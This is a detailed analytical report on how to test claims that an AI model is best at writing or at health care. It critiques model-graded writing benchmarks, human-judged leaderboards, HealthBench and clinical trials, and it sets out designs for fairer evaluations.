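"Writing" also covers tasks with conflicting standards. An email to a landlord should be short and clear, and a business report has to match its sources. A short story may succeed because it surprises the reader, which a report should rarely do. When professional writers compared models for Surge AI, they found GPT-5.2 excellent at emails and marketing copy but weaker at creative work. A developer that calls its model the best at writing therefore needs to specify the kind of writing and the intended readers.

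### Claude as a literary critic

Skilled readers are slow and expensive, so many writing benchmarks use model graders instead. EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a popular leaderboard for short fiction, costs about $10 per model to run. According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide to the third version, each model writes three pieces for each of 32 prompts. The prompts target things that models do badly, such as humor, romance and unusual narrators, because the grader could no longer distinguish the top models on the second version.

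Claude Sonnet 4 first marks each piece against a rubric, a list of criteria each worth points. It then compares pieces by models with similar scores, picks a winner on each of nine criteria, and records the size of each win with one to five plus signs. Software turns the wins into ratings on a scale that fixes the model DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 points and the much weaker ministral-3b at 200.

EQ-Bench's makers try to correct for some of the grader's biases. To stop long answers from winning on length, they cut each piece to 4,000 characters, so the grader never sees the end of a longer story. Two of the nine criteria penalize showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. The makers warn that Claude may reward the stock phrases that language models overuse. They do not correct for self-bias, the tendency of a model to give higher marks to its own writing, though they have known about it for some time.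 An older test of graders on EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* has separate columns for bias toward a model's own work and toward its family's.

GPT-5's 2025 score of 90.30 must come from the rubric, because on the rating scale it would put GPT-5 below ministral-3b, so it can't be compared with the ratings of newer models. In late April 2026, *The best AI models for copywriting* (2026), a page by EVY, which sells a writing tool, listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 2,216 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 2,024. The two models had identical ratings in August on Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, where professional writers are the judges. Self-bias could explain why a Claude grader put the Claude model so far ahead. Another possible explanation is that Hemingway-bench includes business and everyday writing, which GPT-5.5 may be better at than fiction.

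Surge AI, which runs a competing leaderboard, reports that EQ-Bench's grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. It gives no sample size, and "as little as" suggests this was the lowest of several results. Surge AI's examples are more useful than the percentage because readers can judge them for themselves.

In one comparison, a user asked for a story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2's story had four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended long after college, with the narrator looking back on a law degree and a divorce. Several human judges unanimously preferred a version by Gemini 3 Flash. The EQ-Bench grader scored Kimi's higher on seven of the nine criteria, including coherence and following the instructions. It marked Kimi's down for wordiness and poetic excess, but by too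 little to affect the result.

The Kimi story may have benefited from a halo effect, in which a grader's mark on one criterion influences its marks on the others. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of this in preliminary tests. Marks for fluency and originality rose and fell together, so the grader could not distinguish a polished but derivative text from a rough but original one. To address this, the researchers requested a mark for each criterion separately.

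Using several graders also helps. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) had five models from different companies score each text without being told which method had produced it, and instructed them to judge the quality of ideas rather than length. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a benchmark in which seven models graded 500 stories by each model tested. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a tone. Epoch AI nonetheless labels the benchmark "Flawed".

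A panel of graders can't correct a bias that all its members share. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts compared reviews of scientific literature and ranked the human-written ones first. A Qwen model that graded the same kind of work rated the human authors at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2490. The researchers concluded that the grader was scoring model-like fluency as quality. If graders from other companies do the same, a panel will favor whichever model's prose sounds most like typical AI writing.

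### Criteria written for each request

Most customers need emails and reports more often than stories. *WritingBench* (2025) has requests closer to their work, 1,239 of them across six domains and 100 subdomains. As *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) explains, each request has its own five criteria. For a letter recalling a faulty heater, these might include whether the letter identifies the affected models and tells owners what to do. A small model trained on 50,000 human-annotated samples scores the responses, and its scores match human judgments 83% of the time.

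Criteria like these work well for checking whether a model followed its instructions, but they are much less reliable for judging quality. Surge AI gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon, which can meet every stated requirement and still be dull.

Scores also depend on the grader. In *Writer-R1* (2026), several models and a group of human experts marked answers to WritingBench. The paper warns that absolute scores from different grading setups are not directly comparable.

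An example of good work can make a grader more reliable. *RAVEL* (2026) compared a model grader's choices with ratings by 36 trained annotators with backgrounds in writing. Of the aids tested, a high-quality reference text helped most, raising agreement by 36% on complete pieces. A reference text suits a task like a recall letter, where good answers resemble each other. For a poem, it could lead the grader to mark down a good answer that takes a different approach.

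### Graders tested against readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check on graders of fiction. It pairs more popular stories with less popular ones from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from shared prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story had appeared later and so had less time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs by length, because the longer story had been the more popular one 65% of the time.

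Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best ready-made grader, picking the story that was more popular on Reddit in 73% of 2,480 pairs. Small models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of quality, since they also reflect jokes, timing and the author's reputation.

However, people wrote all of these stories, while a launch claim is about stories that models write. Graders did much worse on model-written stories. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the best of their trained graders to pick the best and worst in each set. Crowd workers preferred the grader's best story to its worst only 56.4% of the time. Fein, Russo and colleagues' earlier version of *LitBench* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at this. The trained grader also scored between 47% and 54% on four of five other collections,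 which are mostly AI-written text.

A grader this weak can hide a large difference between models. Suppose readers prefer model A's story to model B's in 60% of pairs, and the grader agrees with readers 56.4% of the time, whichever model wrote the better story. The share of pairs in which it picks A is:

0.60 × 56.4% + 0.40 × 43.6% = 51.3%

A clear preference among readers has almost disappeared. If the grader also has a bias toward B's style, it could put B first.

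The graders in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree with readers more often. A developer can test this by having people judge a few hundred pairs of texts from current models, then publish how often its grader agrees with them.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

A developer that uses human judges still has to decide whom to ask, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) shows how much this choice matters. In the study, writers with MFAs (graduate degrees in creative writing) and three AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

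The models worked under two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

The judges were 28 MFA-trained writers, who never saw their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated general readers. Each compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt without knowing which was which, then chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study with the same 28 expert judges, explains that researchers hid the source because readers are biased against text they believe is AI-written.

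The study gives its main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as wins per loss. When experts judged fine-tuned style, they chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, or about three wins for every loss. The odds ratio is higher, at 8.16, because it divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt (74 to 26, or 2.85) by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74, or 0.35). The table gives estimated shares of wins. The study reports those for fine-tuned AI, and the others follow from its odds ratios.

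| Judges | Question | Prompted AI's share of wins | Fine-tuned AI's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | Writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| MFA-trained writers | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Under the first condition, the two groups disagreed about which writing was better. A developer could truthfully have reported that readers preferred its model's prose to that of trained writers, and a critic could have reported the opposite. Each would have needed to say which group of readers they were describing.

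The MFA-trained writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did about the quality of the prompted excerpts. Agreement was 0.41 out of a possible 1 among the writers and 0.08, barely above chance, among the general readers. The general readers' average preference of 57% for the AI text is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them would like.

Chakrabarty and colleagues traced part of the experts' dislike of prompted AI to habits such as clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and experts tended to reject excerpts with high detection scores. Fine-tuning roughly doubled how often experts preferred the AI's text, at a median cost of $81 per author for fine-tuning and producing the text. A publisher might therefore gain more by training a model on suitable text than by switching to the one that leads a leaderboard.

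These results cover models from 2024, short excerpts and imitations of famous authors. They also compare AI with people. To support a claim that one model leads others, an evaluator would need to run the same kind of test between different companies' models.

### Professional writers on Hemingway-bench

In Surge AI's Hemingway-bench, judges compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. The judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. The writing tasks include bedtime stories, letters to landlords and verse in the style of the 1950s Beat poets. Surge AI had collected over 5,000 comparisons when it described the method.

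These were the leading ratings in August 2026, with 95% intervals:

| Rank | Model | Rating | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1118 | 1097–1139 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1075 | 1053–1097 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1069 | 1053–1085 |
| 4 (tie) | Kimi K3 | 1066 | 1044–1088 |
| 4 (tie) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1066 | 1048–1084 |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1061 | 1040–1082 |

Fable's 43-point lead over second-place Gemini 3.6 Flash is larger than the combined margin of error, about 30 points, so it is probably real. On the usual Elo scale, judges would choose Fable's answer over Gemini's about 56% of the time. The models in third to ninth place are too close to Gemini to separate from it with confidence.

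Rankings on Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* change quickly. In April, Google models held the first three places, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash's rating fell from 1088 to 1053 between April and August, possibly because stronger models had joined. Epoch AI points out that ratings based on comparisons can change even when the stories don't. The August table also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can use it to show that its current model leads.

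This is better evidence than a model grader's score, but Surge AI doesn't report how often its judges agree with each other. Its main table also combines fiction, business writing and everyday writing into one score, which can hide a large difference between genres, as the judges' comments on GPT-5.2 show. Surge AI's commercial interest in human feedback is a concern here too.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

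In August 2025, OpenAI supported its claim about GPT-5's writing by comparing a poem by GPT-5 with one by GPT-4o. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which Willison called a "surprise deprecation". Many users complained that GPT-5's answers were short and flat and that they missed the older model's warmth. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

The complaints are weak evidence that GPT-5 wrote worse. The people who complained knew which model they were using, and many had grown attached to the old one. Their complaints were also often about conversation or companionship rather than drafts of essays and letters. And a product with so many users can attract a huge number of complaints even if most people like it. If 100 million people use both models, 70% prefer the new one, and only 1% of the others complain, there will be 300,000 complaints.

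The episode does show that preferences vary, since some people who had used both models wanted the one OpenAI had presented as weaker at writing. These people can't tell from an average score which model to use.

### What one score leaves out

A reader who compares two short texts mostly judges the sentences. Other qualities need separate tests.

A well-written text can fail to follow the brief. In another of Surge AI's examples, a distraught mother wanted a message telling her partner that she was leaving him and that the children would stay with him. In one model's draft, she promised him plenty of time with them, as if she were taking them away. EQ-Bench's grader praised that draft for its organization and varied sentences.

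A model that leads on style may not lead on factual accuracy. Fronset's *Style Comes Cheap; Faithful Long-Form Writing Is Where LLMs Diverge* scores up to 32 models on several writing jobs. GPT-6.2 Astra led on describing a writer's voice (9.77 out of 10) and on titles, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on summaries of reports, and Grok 4.7 on analysis that had to stay faithful to its references. Fronset sells access to models and the leads may be small, but the split is still a good reason to test accuracy separately. Model graders may miss factual errors. In *LitReview Arena*, the grader was reasonably good at checking whether a review covered the expected papers but had trouble telling sound analysis from plausible mistakes.

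Variety can be judged only across many outputs. If ten best men each ask a model for a wedding speech, each may be delighted with his own, even if all ten open with the same joke. Voters who each see one speech can't notice the repetition. EQ-Bench counts repeated words and phrases, but a model could repeat a plot in different words. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research in which reliance on AI made people's creative writing collectively less diverse.

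Many customers revise what a model gives them. A plain draft with a sound structure may save a speechwriter more time than a polished one that argues the wrong point. Readers who see only the first draft can't measure the time saved. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their cost estimates leave out the human work of turning AI text into a publishable book.

### Testing a claim to be best at writing

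An evaluator should first name the genres, such as work emails, reports based on supplied documents, speeches and short fiction. For each genre, it would commission 200 briefs from people who need that kind of text and keep them private until the test ends. With 200 briefs, the evaluator has about an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40% between two models, even if the readers of each brief all agree.

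Each model would write three texts for every brief, at the settings customers normally get. A single text might be unusually good or bad by luck. Three texts would also give some indication of how much quality varies, which a customer who asks only once should know.

The intended readers should judge each text. Managers would judge work emails and people who buy novels would judge fiction, with a separate panel of trained writers for comparison. All judges would see the two models' texts in random order, with the same formatting and without the models' names. If two readers judge every pair, four genres require 4,800 comparisons. At 15 minutes each, these would take 1,200 hours and cost $14,400 at the $12 an hour that Fein and colleagues paid crowd workers, or $120,000 at $100 an hour for professionals.

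The evaluator should publish how often readers agree, and have each reader judge at least 20 pairs. If model A wins 60% of comparisons, every reader might choose A about 60% of the time, or 60% of readers might always choose A while the rest always choose B. In the second case, two in five customers would be better off with B. The evaluator needs repeated judgments from the same person to tell the two cases apart.

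Fact-checkers would count errors in the reports. To measure variety, the evaluator would have each model write 20 texts for a few of the briefs, and readers would look for repeated openings, plots and jokes. To measure how useful the drafts are for revision, the evaluator would assign them to professional writers at random, record how long each writer takes to produce a version they would publish under their own name, and have judges compare the finished texts blind.

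If one of the two models had a significant lead among the intended readers of every genre, and did no worse on accuracy, variety and revision, its developer could call it the better writer. A mixed result would support a narrower claim, such as "58% of regular fiction readers preferred our model's short stories to its closest rival's".

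## Evidence for leadership in health care

Patients often can't tell whether medical advice is right, because dangerous advice can be as clear and friendly as good advice. Health claims therefore need evidence beyond patients' own judgments, ranging from answers to exam questions to the recovery of patients in clinics. Evidence from closer to patients better supports a claim like "best for health", but it takes longer to collect and is much scarcer.

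### Exam questions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports that models have largely reached the ceiling of traditional tests of medical knowledge, so these tests can hardly separate the leaders. It also cites research in which models scored well on exam questions about medical images without receiving the images. A high score on such questions may therefore be weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

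Exams also leave out a large part of a doctor's work, which is identifying the symptoms that matter. An exam question might list a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to bright light, but a real patient may mention only the headache.

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere built *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) to evaluate models on a range of medical tasks. Nigam Shah, one of those researchers, described OpenAI's HealthBench as complementary to MedHELM, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A wider range of tasks improves content validity, but a hospital that wants help with discharge letters should still look for results on that task.

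### How HealthBench marks a conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI cited when it launched GPT-5, consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. OpenAI produced them partly with AI and partly by having people look for models' weaknesses, and it selected difficult ones. The model under test writes the next reply.

Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, about ten per conversation. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. Each criterion adds points for something a good reply should contain or subtracts them for a fault. A model grader checks the criteria one at a time. The score for a conversation is its total points divided by the highest possible total, and the benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

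Inspect Evals gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants her to start insulin. She is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. Here are the criteria, with marks for two invented replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 0 |
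| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 22 | | 14 (64%) | 12 (55%) |

Reply A wins even though it contains made-up information. That may be fair if the made-up detail is a harmless statistic, but it would be a serious mistake if the detail is a dose. A customer can't tell from a single score which of these happened.

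OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but a grader that agrees this well could still have a consistent bias, such as favoring its own company's style.

OpenAI also had physicians write replies. Those working without AI scored 13%, while OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 49%. Physicians who could see and edit those models' replies scored 48%, so their edits did not raise the score. The 13% probably understates what doctors know, because completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and a busy doctor is likely to write a short answer.

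Inspect Evals reran the test on several models. These are the scores in percent, with the standard errors of the reruns in brackets:

| Model | HealthBench, OpenAI | HealthBench, rerun | HealthBench Hard, OpenAI | HealthBench Hard, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60 | 50.5 (2.1) | 32 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 46.6 (1.9) | 19 | 24.3 (2.0) |
| o1 | 42 | 39.8 (1.9) | 8 | 18.0 (1.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 38.7 (1.8) | 2 | 20.5 (1.7) |

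On the main test, the four models finished in the same order, but o3's lead over Claude shrank from 25 points to 12. On the harder subset, Claude went from 6 points behind o1 to slightly ahead, a lead small enough to be due to chance. These differences don't prove that OpenAI inflated its scores, because the reruns used a different grader, GPT-4o mini, and only 250 conversations from each set, and Google had replaced the version of Gemini that OpenAI tested. Finding out whether OpenAI's grader favors OpenAI's models would require several graders and physicians to mark the same replies.

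### When the developer writes the test

OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed 15,079 initial conversations to 525 cases. Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* reports that these cases involve medical advice, writing and documentation, and research, and that at least three physicians worked on each rubric. The scoring adjusts for reply length because long answers can gain marks just by mentioning more things (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

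The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's results from the test's launch. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals, and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and physicians 43.7. The product setup added about 11 points, roughly ten times GPT-5.4's lead over Claude.

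That 1.1-point lead could easily be due to chance. The standard error in Inspect Evals' reruns was about 1.9 points for 250 conversations. If scores vary as much from case to case on HealthBench Professional, 525 cases would give a standard error of about 1.3 points for each model.

*MDIA* objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it both provides a benchmark and sells models. OpenAI's use of physicians is one way this could matter. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that feedback from the company's network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries shapes how ChatGPT responds and also becomes grading criteria. These numbers nearly match those for HealthBench, so many of the same doctors may have worked on both ChatGPT and the benchmark. If so, OpenAI's models have had more opportunity than their rivals to learn what these doctors prefer.

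However, OpenAI selected cases partly because they were difficult for its own leading models, which should lower those models' scores more than their rivals'. By June 2026, the highest score listed on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* was 66.0, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. All four results on that list were self-reported, and a reader would also need to know whether Fable's fallback model had answered some of the cases. Still, a test is more credible if competitors can outscore the company that created it.

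OpenAI's June announcement also compares its models with doctors. Physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel reviewed 3,500 replies from physicians and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and OpenAI's older models. OpenAI also says the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the rates. Neither result involves another company's model, so both are evidence of progress at OpenAI rather than a lead over other developers.

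### Simulated cases and harmful errors

Some independent tests count dangerous mistakes directly. Wu and colleagues based theirs, NOHARM, on 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers changed details to protect patients' privacy and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale from harmful to essential. The researchers classed an error as severe only if all three had given the action the most extreme rating.

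Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The model grader often counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it, so the absolute error rates may be too high, and models that write briefly may look worse than they are.

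Four specialist products that search the medical literature before answering had the lowest error rates. As a group, they beat the four top-scoring general-purpose models. A company that claims to have the best AI for medical consultations therefore has to compare it with these products as well as other chatbots.

Models can also rank differently on harm from omissions than on harm from recommendations. *IatroBench* (2026), which had a preregistered analysis plan, measured both in six models. Claude Opus had an average omission harm of 0.79, against 1.13 for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 caused less harm through its recommendations (0.09 against 0.16). A customer's choice between them may therefore depend on whether missed diagnoses or bad prescriptions are the greater worry. Opus also did the grading, which weakens the evidence for its lead on omissions.

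Using models to answer patients' questions carries similar risks. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions.

Other simulations test whether a model can carry out a task. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has 100 tasks in an electronic health record system, such as following up on an abnormal lab result. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks, and part of the grading checks what the model changed in the patient's record. These tasks are closer to clinical work than a conversation is, but with only 100 of them, the standard error of a model's score can be as large as 5 points.

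NOHARM also included a randomized study of 101 physicians. They wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but scored lower than leading models working alone. Many left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If physicians use one model's advice more fully than another's, the model that scores best on its own may not be the most useful to them.

### The Oxford trial

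Members of the public had even more trouble using models' knowledge. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK. The trial was preregistered, according to its published title as cited by mivision (2026).

Doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

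The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports these results:

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

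The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the gap. Users often didn't know what information the model needed. Small changes in wording led to very different answers. The models often mixed good and bad advice, which users couldn't tell apart. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that many users had given incomplete or incorrect information, although the models also made mistakes.

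The headache scenario shows how much wording can matter. The model advised a user who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to the emergency room. When another user described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase, the model recommended aspirin and staying home, Bean told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*.

Communication accounts for most of the 60-point gap in identifying conditions. It explains fewer of the errors in choosing a course of action, because the models got that wrong 44% of the time even when they had the full scenario. A developer could improve identification by training its model to ask better questions, but choosing the right action also requires better judgment about urgency.

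OpenAI replied that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since addressed some of the concerns. This is plausible, since GPT-4o dates from 2024, and repeating the trial with current models would test it. The participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have, whereas someone with a real headache can answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover.

The Oxford trial is unusual because it randomly assigned people to different companies' models, which is the comparison needed to support a claim that one model leads the others. But none of the three groups did better than the control group, so the trial gives little evidence that even the best of these models helped.

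### Emergencies and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance to produce 16 versions of each scenario, or 960 tests.

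ChatGPT Health handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well, but in 52% of emergency cases it advised less urgent care than physicians had. Its suicide hotline alerts appeared more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

OpenAI said the study did not reflect how people use the product. According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, the company said ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people add context by answering follow-up questions. The researchers had told it to pick one of four letters, from A (stay home) to D (go to the emergency department now), without asking any questions.

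*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that objection. It first found that the 52% came from 64 responses to only four scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health had recommended too little urgency in 33 of the 64 responses, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. A physician who audited the new study did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

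The researchers then ran the 60 scenarios on six general-purpose models. On the same four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. Given a message written as a patient might write it, they under-triaged 50% of the time when they replied in their own words and 21% when they had to answer with one letter. In every miss in their own words, the models advised getting care the same day, which the graders scored as C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours). They often also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a test reading was high or symptoms returned.

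The format also changed which model came first across all 60 scenarios:

| Format | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.8% |
| Original wording, free answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash (tie) | 81.7% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each have picked a format in which one of their models led or tied for the lead. With 60 scenarios, each score has a standard error of up to about 5 points, so some of these changes may be luck.

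This supports OpenAI's objection to the 52% figure as an estimate of what happens to real users. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product or its suicide alerts. They recommend a test in which the model can ask questions and receives answers scripted by the researchers.

### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2025 it introduced AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit but left every decision to them. A green mark meant no concerns, yellow came with advice, and red came with a warning the officer had to read before continuing.

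*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

The study reports how much each kind of error fell and how many visits it took to prevent one error, so we can estimate the error rates. The tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. Since this was a 13% reduction, the original rate must have been about 55%.

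| Kind of error | Reduction | Estimated rate without the tool | Estimated rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 55% | 48% |

These are large improvements for a tool that only gives advice. But the physicians judged written records, and a warning can lead an officer to write better notes without treating the patient differently. In follow-up calls, which fewer than 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant.

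OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physician reviewers. Several authors worked for OpenAI and others for Penda. The reviewers did not know which group each record came from, which protects against much of the potential bias. The researchers also reported that treatment errors fell by 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of records, compared with 13% when the physicians did, which shows why human reviewers mattered.

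A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, looked at patients' recovery. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The published paper lists three Penda employees among its authors and none from OpenAI.

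Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. However, the groups had different mixes of clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. After adjusting for clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped a little, but the trial doesn't establish that it did.

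Experts again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. None of the trial's 33 hospitalizations and deaths appeared to result from the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. They cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

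Together, the two studies show why better records are weak evidence of better health. They also compare one system with usual care, as most medical AI trials do, so they provide no evidence that GPT-4o was a better choice than another company's model.

### A trial that would support "best for health"

"Health" is too broad for one trial, so the developer should first name a user and a task. For example, it might claim that its model is the best at helping adults with a new symptom decide how soon to get care.

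An evaluator could recruit people waiting at urgent care clinics and emergency departments, and people calling nurse advice lines. Before seeing or speaking to a clinician, each person would be randomly assigned to consult model A, model B or their usual sources, and would write down what they would have done next. They would then get their normal care, so bad advice could not delay treatment. The trial should include usual sources because a model can outperform the other model and still be no better than a search engine, as the Oxford results suggest.

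Physicians who don't know which source a patient used would judge from the eventual diagnosis how urgently the patient had needed care. The evaluator would separately report missed emergencies, unnecessary emergency visits, dangerous recommendations and important omissions. To justify a claim of leadership, a model should miss significantly fewer emergencies than its rival without doing meaningfully worse on the other three measures.

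If model A misses 10% of emergencies and model B misses 20%, the evaluator needs about 200 emergencies per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 2,000 patients per model if one in ten has an emergency. But if a tenth of those patients are over 75, the trial would include only about 20 emergencies per model in that age group. The evaluator should therefore recruit extra patients from groups that may get worse results, such as older people and those who speak another language at home, or limit the claim to the groups it tested properly.

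Before the trial starts, the evaluator should register the model versions, settings, outcomes, subgroups and number of patients. Otherwise, a developer with four kinds of harm and ten subgroups to choose from could almost always find one comparison that favors its model.

This trial would measure decisions. A claim that patients recover better requires a second trial in clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to one model or the other. If treatment fails for 2.0% of patients with one model and 1.8% with the other, an evaluator needs about 73,000 patients per model to detect the difference, and more after accounting for patients who share a clinician. Korom and colleagues recorded 40,745 visits with consent in 79 days. At that rate, the trial would take more than nine months.

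OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so both models would probably be out of date before the waiting-room trial ended. The evaluator could keep a private set of cases with scripted patient answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, and run each new version on it. The developer would drop the claim if a new version missed more emergencies than the trial version. If an update changed how the model questions patients, the evaluator would have to repeat the trial.

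## Who the evaluators are, who pays them and what they may see

Trials with patients and blind reviews by programmers need an organizer that can pay for them, has access to the models and doesn't mind who wins. Few evaluators meet all of these conditions. These are the main ones:

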